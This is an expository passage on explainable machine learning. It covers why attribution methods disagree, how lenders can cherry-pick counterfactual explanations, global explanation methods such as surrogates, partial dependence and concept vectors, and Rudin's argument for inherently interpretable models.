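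The gradient and SmoothGrad consistently agreed with each other, as did gradient × input and integrated gradients, but neither method in one pair agreed well with either in the other. This split is expected under the function-approximation framework of Han and colleagues, in which the first pair adds noise to the input and the second scales it. Even a simple linear function can produce such a split. For 3x₁ + x₂ at (0.1, 1), the gradient is (3, 1) and gradient × input is (0.3, 1), so the two methods rank the inputs in opposite orders, though both sets of scores are correct.

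The methods disagreed more on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, perhaps because its twenty inputs can be ranked in many more ways. They also disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression, a much simpler model. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods are more likely to produce "differently false explanations". This may be part of the reason, but it can't explain why the methods disagreed at all on logistic regression, where there is very little to get wrong because the model just converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability.

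For text, the researchers used a network that sorts sentences from news articles into four topics, with each word as an input. They compared each method's top 11 words, a quarter of the average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so on average about one position in eleven matched, or fewer. Two random rankings of 44 words would score about 0.02, so this is better than chance but not by much. Rank agreement is a strict measure, though, because a word that moves from fourth place to fifth counts as a complete mismatch. The gradient and gradient × input had 61 per cent of their top words in common, compared with 25 per cent for random lists. The researchers also tried measures that give partial credit for nearby positions, which showed slightly less disagreement.

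For images, LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions of each photograph, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored individual pixels, and their rankings were practically uncorrelated (0.001). Krishna and colleagues conclude that disagreement could depend heavily on how finely the image is divided. That is plausible, since ranking a few regions is easier than ranking thousands of pixels. But they used different methods for regions and pixels, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the division from the effect of the methods.

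### How practitioners chose

The researchers then ran an online study of what people do when explanations conflict. It also had 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from industry.

Each participant saw five pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions. In 68 per cent of the responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. This figure doesn't measure how often explanations disagree in general, because the researchers picked the examples to show various levels of agreement.

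When asked which explanation they would rely on, participants answered "it depends" in 38 per cent of cases. Those who chose tended to favour KernelSHAP. In about a third of their reasons, participants cited the theory behind a method or the paper that introduced it. In another third, they said one explanation matched their intuition better, and in 23 per cent, they said LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Going by intuition is particularly risky because if a network relies on something it shouldn't, the explanation that reveals this will probably look wrong, and a person who trusts intuition will reject it.

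In the study, 86 per cent of practitioners either used arbitrary rules to resolve disagreements or didn't know how to resolve them. This figure is based on only the 14 people who said they had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, such as preferring software with good documentation. Five had no method, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. With so few people, the percentage could easily be quite different in another sample, but it would be surprising if most practitioners had a principled method that these 14 had missed.

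One participant did give a good answer, writing that the choice depends on whether one wants to compare the case with a baseline individual or to understand the model's immediate local behaviour. Integrated gradients serves the first purpose, and the gradient serves the second.

### When a disagreement is real

Sarpong and Commey (2026) base their reply to the 2022 study on this point in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They argue that it would be strange for two methods to agree if they compute different quantities. A disagreement is evidence about the model only to the extent that both methods use the same baseline, way of removing inputs, path from baseline to input, and distribution of altered inputs. To the extent that these choices differ, the disagreement reflects them instead.

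They propose four steps for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input in the same way. For the bank, one method might explain the probability of default and the other the raw score that the network converts into a probability.
2. Compare the baselines and the ways of replacing a removed input.
3. Estimate each method's sampling error by comparing its scores with those from a much larger number of samples or steps.
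4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the methods still differ once all of this matches.

Much of the 2022 study passes the first and third steps. Krishna and colleagues compared regions only with regions and pixels only with pixels. They also increased the number of samples until the scores stopped changing much, or used far more samples than the methods' inventors recommend. For COMPAS, they ran KernelSHAP on all 128 combinations of the seven inputs, which makes the Shapley values exact. So sampling noise is unlikely to have caused the large disagreements.

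Most of the pairs fail at the second step. Integrated gradients need a baseline, which the gradient does not have. LIME and KernelSHAP remove inputs instead of adding noise to them as SmoothGrad does. The low correlations between such methods are therefore poor evidence that the network's behaviour is indeterminate or that explaining it is a matter of opinion. Still, practitioners routinely read these rankings as competing answers to the same question, and hardly any of those asked had a sound way to choose between them.

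However, Sarpong and Commey overstate their case in two places. First, they cite the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that disagreement is mathematically unavoidable, but that theorem concerns what one can infer from a single method's scores. Second, disagreement between methods that make different choices can still be informative about the model. In the earlier single-input example, the model's output rises to a peak and is falling again by the time the input reaches its actual value. The integrated gradients score is positive and the gradient is negative. Anyone who knows what each method computes can work out from these opposite signs that the output has passed its peak.

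The protocol also leaves little room for a substantive disagreement. For example, Shapley values and integrated gradients divide the output of x₁²x₂ differently even when the output, inputs and baseline are the same. Both calculations are exact, so under the four steps this is a substantive disagreement. But the methods take different paths from the baseline to the input, so by Sarpong and Commey's own principle the disagreement reflects the choice of path. If the paths matched too, it is hard to see what could still differ except through a software mistake. The protocol is best used to find out which choice caused a disagreement.

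When two explanations disagree, sometimes one of them is wrong. One test is to replace a network's trained weights with random ones and see whether the explanation changes, as it should. Sarpong and Commey collect evidence that guided backpropagation, a method that makes heatmaps for images, fails this test. A heatmap that barely depends on the trained weights is not evidence about what the network has learned, so if guided backpropagation conflicts with another method, we shouldn't conclude that both are right about different questions. Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone who publishes attribution scores report such a test, along with the baseline, the number of samples and the other settings.

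### Choosing the convenient explanation

A developer debugging a network has no reason to prefer one correct explanation over another unless it helps more in finding the bug. But when a bank refuses an applicant, the applicant may want to sue and the bank may want to avoid a lawsuit. The bank chooses which explanation to give, so if several are correct, it can pick the one that suits it.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example in which a lender tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender had said it preferred explanations that change as few features as possible, and by that rule it should have given her the one about gender.

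More generally, they define an explanation as cherry-picked if it isn't the top-ranked of all the counterfactuals that the provider's models and search methods produce for one person. The ranking follows the provider's rule, with a fixed way of breaking ties. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so a provider who carelessly reports the second-best counterfactual is also cherry-picking.

A provider can get around the definition by choosing the rule after seeing the candidates. Hinns and colleagues give the example of a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. One counterfactual raises her income to €28,000 and changes her gender. Another raises her income to €26,000, makes her job permanent and adds a year to her age. A provider who picks the counterfactual with the fewest changes would choose the first, which changes two features rather than three. Minimising the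 overall distance, with each feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1, would instead lead to the second, which leaves gender unchanged and has a distance of 1.025, compared with 1.044 for the first. Both rules are standard, and an outsider told only about the distance rule has no obvious reason to object.

To see whether an auditor could catch this, the researchers simulated a dishonest provider using the Adult dataset, a standard collection of census records. For each person, the provider ran DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals, with ten different random seeds. It avoided reporting changes to sex, marital status or relationship wherever it could. The auditor had all the code. When the provider claimed to report the closest counterfactual, the auditor could see that some were not the closest. When the provider claimed to minimise the number of changes, the auditor found no evidence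 of dishonesty in the first ten people's results, because counterfactuals with the same number of changes were so common, but found it in the results of eight of the first 100 people.

An auditor who doesn't know the random seeds has a harder job. The researchers varied the seeds for the model and for the search, ran each version with and without the ban on sensitive features, and averaged the results over 500 people. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the restricted search produced better explanations, with fewer changes on average than the unrestricted one, even though the ban removes options. DiCE stops at the first counterfactual it finds, so luck affects the result as much as the ban does. An auditor who looked only at average quality could not reliably distinguish the dishonest provider from an unlucky honest one.

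People who see only the explanations are even worse off. Hinns and colleagues prove that they cannot detect cherry-picking if nothing limits the models, methods and ranking rules that the provider might have used. A single better counterfactual proves cherry-picking, but ruling it out requires checking every candidate. In the case of the Austrian mobile customer, the Court of Justice suggested telling such customers how different data would have changed the outcome. A company can do this truthfully and still leave out the most revealing example.

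Whether the provider cherry-picked by departing from its own rule is a matter of fact, even if nobody outside the company can establish it. The researchers therefore trust standard procedures and reproducible code more than attempts to detect cherry-picking afterwards. For example, a regulator could require lenders to register the ranking rule, the search program and the seeds before any applications arrive.

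Registration wouldn't guarantee that the rule is fair. A bank could register the rule "never report a change in gender", and following it would not count as cherry-picking under the definition. The bank could defend the rule by saying that an applicant can't act on advice to be a man. That defence is reasonable if the applicant wants to know how to get a loan next year, but not if she wants to know whether the bank discriminated against her. She needs to be able to choose which question the explanation answers, or at least to have someone on her side run the model.

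### Training a network so that its explanations agree

Another response to disagreement is to train the network to reduce it. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, add a term to the training objective that rewards agreement between two explanation methods, the gradient and integrated gradients. A setting λ between 0 and 1 determines how much agreement counts relative to accurate predictions.

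They tested this on three tabular datasets, and it worked. On California housing data, pairwise rank agreement between the two methods rose from 87 to 96 per cent on cases the network had not seen in training. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the training objective did not include, rose from 56 to 79 per cent. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in a test on electricity data, and the networks remained more accurate than linear models.

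The network did not learn to produce agreement by making all the explanations equally meaningless, and some explanations improved. The researchers tested this by adding random inputs with no predictive value and counting how often these appeared among the five inputs ranked most important. The figure fell from 11.8 to 9.1 per cent for LIME on the electricity data, and from 43.1 to less than 1 per cent for SmoothGrad on bank marketing data.

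The agreement seems to come partly from making the network simpler. As λ increased, the network's output became closer to a linear function, whose gradient is the same everywhere. But making the network more linear by penalising large weights instead hardly improved agreement. This is less surprising if the integrated gradients include the usual multiplication by the input, because the two methods can then disagree even on a linear function. At (0.1, 1), for example, they rank the inputs of 3x₁ + x₂ in opposite orders.

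Schwarzschild and colleagues say that when explainers agree, the choice between them has fewer consequences, which makes their interpretation "less subjective". This is partly right, because a bank can't pick a convenient ranking if every method gives the same one. But training a network to make explainers agree produces a new network, so it can't settle an argument about a decision the old one has already made. It also makes agreement weaker evidence that a ranking doesn't depend on the methods' particular assumptions, because the agreement partly reflects how well the training worked.

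The method also makes only the rankings agree more. An applicant who wants to know what would happen if she paid off some debt and an auditor who wants to know how she differs from a typical borrower still need different numbers, even if debt ranks first in both lists. The researchers did not test whether people make better judgements about networks trained this way, which they call a crucial question for later work.

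## Explanations of a whole network

An auditor who suspects the bank's network of discrimination needs to know how it treats applicants in general, and the scores that explain one refusal don't show this. Global explanations summarize the network's behaviour on all inputs briefly enough to read. The main post-hoc methods use a simpler model that imitates the network, curves that show the average effect of each input variable, a measure of how much the network's accuracy depends on each variable, or scores for concepts that people have names for.

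Each method loses different information. This is easiest to see with a model so simple that we know everything about it. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. It outputs +1 when the inputs match and −1 when they differ.

### Imitating the network

A surrogate is a readable model, such as a decision tree or a short weighted sum, trained on many inputs to predict the network's outputs instead of the real outcomes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) mentions an early example, TREPAN, a 1995 method for extracting trees from neural networks. The usual test is fidelity, which for yes-or-no decisions can be the share of cases in which the surrogate and the network agree.

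For the product, the best-fitting weighted sum has a coefficient of zero for both inputs, because raising x₁ raises the output in half the cases and lowers it in the other half. A two-level tree that splits on whether x₁ is positive, then on whether x₂ is, reproduces the model exactly with its four leaves. How much of the model the surrogate captures therefore depends on whether it is a weighted sum or a tree.

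The zero coefficients needn't mislead anyone who also checks how well the surrogate fits. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) proposes a linearity score, which measures how much of the variation in a network's output a linear surrogate reproduces. The product scores zero, so the coefficients are no evidence that the inputs are irrelevant. But Eshbaugh found that some surrogates with high scores predicted the real outcomes worse than linear models trained directly on the data.

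Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, built a program that grows a tree one question at a time. At each step it generates new inputs that resemble the training data, runs the original model on them, and picks the question that best separates the answers. On three medical datasets, its trees agreed with neural networks at F1 scores of 0.84 to 0.997, where 1 is perfect. (With unlimited samples the program would fail on the product. It stops when no single question helps, and asking about x₁ alone leaves an even mix of +1 and −1 on both sides. With a finite sample, chance differences would probably get it past the first step.)

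The researchers argue that a tree which approximates the model well also mirrors its computation, but their own stability test gives reason to doubt this. They extracted ten trees from the same model of diabetes risk, an ensemble of decision trees, and on average two of them had the same question at only 52 per cent of corresponding points. With ten times as many samples, the figure rose to 67 per cent, while an older method reached 25 per cent at best. Different questions don't make a tree wrong. For the product, a tree that starts with x₂ is just as exact as one that starts with x₁, so the order of the questions is not a fact about the model.

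High fidelity therefore shows behavioural faithfulness but not explanatory faithfulness. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls these external and internal fidelity. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) similarly describes tree extraction as a way to approximate what the network does and only guess at why.

Surrogates also leave out whatever would make them too long. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses the aim as minimising a sum of two terms, roughly

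(mismatch with the network) + λ × (complexity of the surrogate)

The maker of the surrogate chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy to give up for brevity. An exact tree can be very large. For the product of ten such inputs, it needs 1,024 leaves, because changing any one input always changes the answer. A shorter tree may be wrong on the cases that matter to an auditor. *NN2Rules* (2022), which presents a method for extracting rule lists, also measures fidelity separately on the cases the network got wrong, because people often use explanations to understand a model's errors.

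### Averaging the effect of one input

A partial dependence curve shows how the average prediction changes with one input. To draw it for late payments, the bank would set every applicant's late payments to zero, leave their other facts alone, and average the predicted risks. It would then repeat this with one late payment, two, and so on. *VINE* (2019) gives the height of the curve at value v, for N applicants, as

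PD(v) = (1/N) × Σᵢ f(applicant i, with the chosen input set to v)

This approach treats an understandable summary as one line per input. For the product, both lines are flat at zero. Setting x₁ to +1, for example, gives an output of +1 in half the cases and −1 in the other half, which average to zero. Drawing a separate curve for each case shows the differences that averaging removes. Half of the curves for x₁ rise from −1 to +1, and the other half fall from +1 to −1. *REPID* (2022) points out that many global methods hide such opposite effects, and that individual curves can reveal them.

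*VINE* describes the curve as the best guess for a prediction given only one input. That is right if the inputs are independent, but income and debts usually aren't, so the bank's curve for income would average over unrealistic applicants, as marginal Shapley values do. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) points out that such applicants can still be the right ones to use for learning how the model responds to unusual inputs.

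### Shuffling one input

Permutation importance measures how much worse a network's predictions get when an input no longer carries information. The bank would shuffle the late-payment counts among its past applicants and compare the network's error before and after. This summarizes the network with one number per input.

Suppose the correct answer in our example is also the product, so that the model starts with no error. Shuffling replaces x₁ with a random value x₁′, and the squared error becomes

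(x₁′x₂ − x₁x₂)² = (x₁′ − x₁)²

because x₂² is always 1. The shuffled value equals the old one half the time, giving an error of 0, and has the opposite sign half the time, giving an error of 4. The average error therefore rises from 0 to 2. Shuffling x₂ has the same effect, and so does shuffling both, so the two scores aren't shares of a total of 4.

Permutation importance doesn't show the direction or shape of an input's effect. It also measures how much an input improves the model's accuracy, which can differ from how much the model relies on it. Molnar and colleagues trained a model to predict random numbers from twenty other random numbers. The model learned accidental patterns in its training data, so averaged Shapley values showed that it used the inputs. On new data, permutation importance identified none of the twenty as relevant, because none of them improved accuracy. A low permutation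 score therefore doesn't prove to an auditor that the bank's network ignores a forbidden input.

### Four correct reports on one model

| Explanation of the product | Report | Mistake a reader could make |
|---|---|---|
| Linear surrogate | Both coefficients are zero | The inputs don't matter |
| Average-effect curves | Both curves are flat | The inputs don't matter |
| Permutation importance | Shuffling either input raises the error from 0 to 2 | Each input has an effect of its own |
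| Two-level tree | Four leaves match the model exactly | The model considers x₁ before x₂ |

All of these reports are correct. No weighted sum of the inputs predicts the product better than a constant does, neither input changes the output on average, and the model cannot be accurate without both inputs. The tree gives the right output in every case. The mistakes come from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

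These mistakes could be serious. Suppose x₁ recorded an applicant's sex and x₂ recorded which of two bank branches received the application. The network would favour men at one branch and women at the other, and an auditor who saw only the average curve for sex would clear the bank. If she also had the permutation scores, she could tell that sex affects decisions in ways that cancel out on average, and would know to look for another input that reverses its effect.

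### Dividing the inputs into regions

The curves become useful again if we draw them separately for each value of x₂. When x₂ is +1 the output equals x₁, and when x₂ is −1 it equals −x₁. Within each of these two regions, every individual curve for x₁ matches the average curve. Regional methods, which lie between local and global explanation, search for divisions like this.

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, bring several of these methods into one framework. Their program takes two explanations of the same model, such as the individual curves and their average, and measures the average gap between them, added up over all inputs. It then looks for a division into K regions that makes the following as small as possible:

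(total disagreement within the regions) + αK

α is a penalty for each region. The program tries up to about 40 cut-off points on each input and keeps the split that leaves the least disagreement. It repeats this within each part until it reaches a set depth or a region gets too small. It then undoes any split that didn't reduce the disagreement enough to justify the penalty. For the product, a single split on either input removes all the disagreement.

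They tested the program on hourly rentals from a bicycle-sharing scheme. The average curve for the time of day had merged the rush-hour peaks of working days with the afternoon peak of other days. For a neural network trained on these data, dividing the data into two regions left 26 per cent of the original disagreement between individual and average curves. Using up to four regions left 10 per cent, and up to eight left 3 per cent.

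The regions also resolved a disagreement between two measures of importance in another model of the same data. Permutation importance ranked "working day" second among ten inputs, while a conditional version, which takes the other inputs into account, gave it no importance. The model used this input, but the day of the week and the list of holidays together provided the same information. Inside the regions, both methods scored "working day" at zero. The program had used it to draw the regions' boundaries, so a reader who looked only at the regional scores would miss its relevance.

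Making explanations agree makes them longer. For a network that uses eight joint angles to predict the distance from a robot arm's tip to a target, the program found eight regions, so the explanation needed 64 curves instead of eight. Herbinger and colleagues concede that this quickly becomes overwhelming. They reduced the number of regions to four by letting the explanation include effects of pairs of inputs. But eight inputs form 28 pairs, so each region then has up to 36 effects, and in two of the four regions the explanations still differed strongly about one pair.

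Smooth effects are the hardest to divide. If x₁ and x₂ could take any value between −1 and 1, splitting at x₂ = 0 would leave a quarter of the average squared disagreement, and ten equal slices would still leave 1 per cent. Unlike training a network to make its explanations agree, this approach leaves the network unchanged, so it can be used to explain decisions the bank has already made. Someone still has to choose α and the depth. Two people could accept the same figures for the disagreement left at each length and still prefer different lengths.

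### Explaining with concepts

These methods help little with images, because a curve for a single pixel would be meaningless to people. Concept-based methods instead describe a network in terms of things people have names for. A prominent example is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network that recognises scenes uses beds to identify bedrooms. She collects images with and without beds and records the values they produce at one layer of the network. She then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of values, which gives a direction from "no bed" to "bed", called the concept vector. For each bedroom image, she calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for "bedroom".

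The TCAV score is the share of images for which it would. According to *α-TCAV* (2026), a score near 1 means that the concept's influence is mostly positive, near 0.5 that it is neutral, and near 0 that it is negative. The score discards the size of the influence, and it can't reveal anything the researcher didn't think to test. (Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, find features first and leave people to name them afterwards.)

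The result depends partly on which random images the researcher uses for comparison. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that the variance of the concept vector falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Using more images removes most of this variation, but the result still depends on where the images come from.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, 2022) measured that effect by explaining one scene classifier with two collections of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal. The top concepts for "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, but were plaything and road with Pascal. A method that labels individual units gave 60 of 123 units very different labels depending on the collection. One unit was labelled "pool table" with one collection and "horse"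 with the other. For 32 concepts present in both collections, the two collections' vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

Both sets of vectors detected their concepts well, so the low similarity between them doesn't prove that either set was wrong. A layer has so many dimensions that many directions can separate the same images. But the low similarity does mean that "the network's concept of a dog" is an incomplete description unless it includes which images were used. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using images similar to those the network was trained on, which is a reason other than taste for preferring one collection.

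They also doubt that networks always use the concepts in the explanations to reach their answers. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder for a model to learn than "bathroom" itself, so it would be odd for the network to recognise the room by first detecting those objects.

Later work shows that a concept vector can easily capture something other than its concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained classifiers for 148 concepts, such as "horse". They collected images without horses that the horse classifier wrongly accepted, and trained a second classifier to detect these false positives. Its training data included no horses labelled as horses. Yet across all the concepts, these second classifiers detected the actual concept with 74 per cent accuracy, compared with 81 per cent for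 the original classifiers and 50 per cent for guessing. An accurate "horse" vector may therefore largely represent the settings in which horses appear.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) show the consequences for an audit in *ICON decomposition*. They trained a network to recognise skin cancer, then added a fake microscope lens to test images. The lens did not appear in the training images, so the network can't have learned to rely on it. As they added the lens to more of the melanoma images, a standard linear classifier's score for the lens rose to as much as 12 per cent of the total importance, although the network had not changed.

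Their own method, ICON, considers all the concepts and the diagnosis together and measures how much of the variation inside the network each one accounts for. It attributed less than 1 per cent of that variation to the lens in the last two layers every time. It also reports the share that no concept on the list explains, since the list may be incomplete or the network may encode a concept in a way a linear method can't detect. ICON still relies on a convention, because it assigns variation that several concepts share to the strongest of them. In simulations with known answers, it was the most accurate of eight methods at the internal layers, though far from perfect.

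Even a correct list of concepts can be too long to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people recruited online to identify concepts in images and predict the classifier's answer. People recognised 72 per cent of the concepts present when they had eight to check, but only 57 per cent when they had 32, which also took them more than twice as long. The accuracy of their predictions hardly changed, at 65 per cent with eight concepts and 64 per cent with 32. People who saw only example images were right 60 per cent of the time.

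The researchers conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. This limit is based mostly on participants' stated preferences. After seeing how accuracy increased with the length of an explanation, 28 per cent chose eight concepts, 33 per cent chose 16, 21 per cent chose 32 and only 6 per cent chose 64. The recognition task tested no more than 32 concepts and performance didn't drop suddenly at that number, so 32 isn't a measured limit of human ability. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and the researchers expect that developers looking for a bug might accept a longer explanation for more accuracy.

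## Models built to be understandable

A surrogate can disagree with the network it imitates, and a list of concepts can include some that the network doesn't use. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that people should avoid this risk by using inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, such as who gets bail or a loan. She reasoned that such a model is its own explanation, so the explanation can't be unfaithful to it.

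### The argument for replacing black boxes

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. She argues that if a post-hoc explanation matched a black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box, because the explanation could be used to make the decisions. If the match is imperfect, the explanation is wrong for some people. If a bank gives an applicant a surrogate rule that agrees with its network in nine cases out of ten, she can't tell whether the rule agrees with the network in her case.

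This objection works well against surrogates but not against every post-hoc explanation. A counterfactual might state that the bank would have approved an applicant if she had made one late payment instead of three. That statement doesn't imitate the network, so it can be exactly true without being able to replace it. Rudin objects to such counterfactuals for a different reason, because the applicant needs the one that is easiest for her to act on, and the bank doesn't know whether she would find it easier to save money or to get a better-paid job.

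A surrogate can also match a model's outputs while using different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's ratings of defendants and claimed that the program depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a program that never uses it. Rudin thinks COMPAS may well be such a program. If courts used a readable model, anyone could check whether race was one of its inputs, though they would still have to test whether other inputs stood in for it.

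Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models are less accurate, calling it a myth at least for tables of meaningful facts. Her main example is a list of three rules that a program called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On these data it is about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of those facts, about 73 per cent of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake.

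In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Readable models were again just as accurate, and one won a prize. Rudin proposed that governments forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least make companies report how accurate the readable models are.

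In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) limits the claim to noisy problems. Two loan applicants with identical records can differ in whether they repay, so no model comes close to perfect accuracy, and a complicated model can be only slightly more accurate than a simple one. By contrast, a photograph of a chair always contains a chair, and very complex neural networks perform best on problems like this. Her argument is therefore much stronger for the bank's loans than for a hospital's scans.

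### What each kind of model asks of its reader

CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises

(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. A reader goes down the list until a rule applies, so each rule covers only the people the rules above it have missed. This is easy to keep track of with three rules but not with thirty.

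An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up their heights:

f(x) = α + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, describes how a program fits one curve at a time while holding the others fixed, cycling through them until they stop changing. The reader has to understand one curve per input. A weighted sum is the special case in which every curve is a straight line, which fits some inputs poorly. Rudin's example is age, because the risk of reoffending falls as people get older and then levels off.

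A network's partial dependence curve can hide opposite effects that cancel out. This doesn't happen in an additive model, because changing one input has the same effect whatever the others are. An additive model therefore can't represent an input whose effect reverses depending on the other inputs. If it were fitted to the product of two independent inputs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, it would always predict zero.

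Rule lists and additive models do not suit photographs, where each input is a single pixel. Rudin helped build a prototype network for recognising birds. During training, the network selects parts of the images, such as the head of one particular sparrow, as prototypes for each species. It then compares each prototype with the parts of a new photograph and predicts the species from a weighted sum of the similarities. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they are based on. The reader has to look at a prototype and the matching part of the photograph and see what makes them alike.

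A concept bottleneck network works in two stages. The first stage takes the photograph and gives a score to each concept on a list that people have chosen, such as "striped wing" or "curved beak". The second stage predicts the species from those scores alone, often with a weighted sum. The reader has to understand the concepts and their weights, and can correct a wrong score to see how the prediction changes. (Whether people really manage any of this is a matter for experiments.)

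### Labels that can mislead

In prototype and concept bottleneck networks, the readable part comes after many layers that nobody can read. The final sum is exact, but a reader who takes the labels at face value can still misunderstand it.

Suppose a concept bottleneck network gives "striped wing" a score of 0.9 for striped birds of one species, 0.7 for striped birds of another, and almost 0 for all other birds. With a cutoff of 0.5, the score identifies striped birds perfectly. But the second stage can use a cutoff of 0.8 to tell the two species apart, so the score contains information about something besides stripes. The explanation "because its wing is striped" would leave out what separated the two species. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove this extra information, but might make the network less accurate.

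Rounding doesn't help if the first stage detects the wrong thing. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that a classifier for "horse" may largely detect the settings in which horses appear. They studied concepts that researchers look for in a finished network, but the first stage of a concept bottleneck also learns from labelled examples, so it could go wrong in the same way.

Prototypes have no labels until a person adds them. The network learns its own measure of similarity, so it may match two patches by their colour or blurred background, even if they look alike to us because both show a sparrow's throat. Rudin describes one prediction with suitable caution, writing that one prototype "seems to be comparing" heads and another "seems to consider" the abdomen and leg.

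In *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations*, Swamy, Frej and Käser (2023) share Rudin's distrust of post-hoc methods but don't want to give up neural networks. In one of their designs, people sort the inputs into meaningful groups, part of the network selects a few groups for each case, and separate sub-networks make the prediction from those groups alone. They describe the resulting explanation as certain to be accurate. The sub-networks do use only the selected groups, but if the part that selects them has access to all the inputs, inputs in the other groups can still affect the prediction.

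All of these are factual mistakes that researchers can test for. For example, they could remove only the stripes from a photograph and see whether the score for "striped wing" falls.

### Choosing the form and the size

The bank doesn't have to choose a baseline or a neighbourhood to explain a readable model, but to build one it has to choose between a rule list and an additive model, decide what counts towards the model's size, and set λ. Rudin says that interpretability depends on the domain and that "there can never be a single definition".

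She cites research suggesting that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two, but she doesn't impose this limit on every model. A bank could have several hundred possible reasons for refusing a loan, each consisting of two or three conditions, and show each refused applicant only the one that applied to them. That explanation would be short and exact, but an auditor would have to read hundreds of reasons. If two reasons applied to the same applicant, the bank could still choose which one to show, and the applicant might fix that problem only to be refused again because of the other.

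Räz looked for a common measure of simplicity in models that nearly everyone calls simple, and didn't find one. He considered only how well a person can grasp which outputs a trained model gives for which inputs. A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so someone who understands it at one point understands it at every point. With a decision tree, you can't infer the prediction in one region from the prediction in another, so you have to start with how the tree divides up all the inputs. Only functions that give the same output for every input belong to both families.

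A function can be simple as a weighted sum but complicated as a decision tree, or the reverse. A weighted sum can count how many of ten statements are true using ten equal coefficients, but a tree needs 1,024 leaves. A tree with four leaves can compute the product of two inputs that are each +1 or −1, but no weighted sum of those inputs can.

According to Räz, a model is harder to grasp when it has more inputs, a larger size, more complicated curves, or more complicated interactions between inputs. Designers often have to accept more of one to get less of another. An additive model allows almost any curve but no interactions. MARS (multivariate adaptive regression splines) builds curves from straight pieces but can multiply inputs together. The program that fits a MARS model measures complexity by adding a penalty for the number of variables to a penalty for the number of splits. Räz says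 no theory determines how to balance the two, so the choice is pragmatic.

He denies that this makes interpretability ill-defined or that anything goes. Mathematicians need different methods to prove different theorems, but they can still check whether a given proof is valid. Similarly, we can say exactly what a reader learns from the curves of an additive model, teach other people to read them, and check that they have understood. This is a good answer to the view that understanding is just a feeling, but it doesn't help a designer who has to pick one form decide which kind of understanding to give up.

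In *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, Pinto and Paquette (2025) built a neural network to detect pupils who "game" an algebra program by guessing or by extracting answers from its hints. They forced all its learned weights to form yes-or-no patterns, such as asking for help and then entering two similar wrong answers. The network flags a pupil if any pattern matches, so the matching pattern is an exact explanation of the flag. A model with a readable form like this can still be long.

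An expert had earlier helped to write 13 patterns for the same task. The network used 132 patterns and had learned none of the expert's. Its patterns of three actions contained 12 features on average, compared with about five in the expert's. Yet the two sets were almost equally accurate, with scores of 0.319 and 0.330 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Pinto and Paquette call their network fully interpretable, although they haven't yet tested its explanations on people. They also refer to the "subjective nature of explainability", but their reason is that explainability depends on users' needs and expectations, which makes it audience-relative and purpose-relative.

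### Many good models for one dataset

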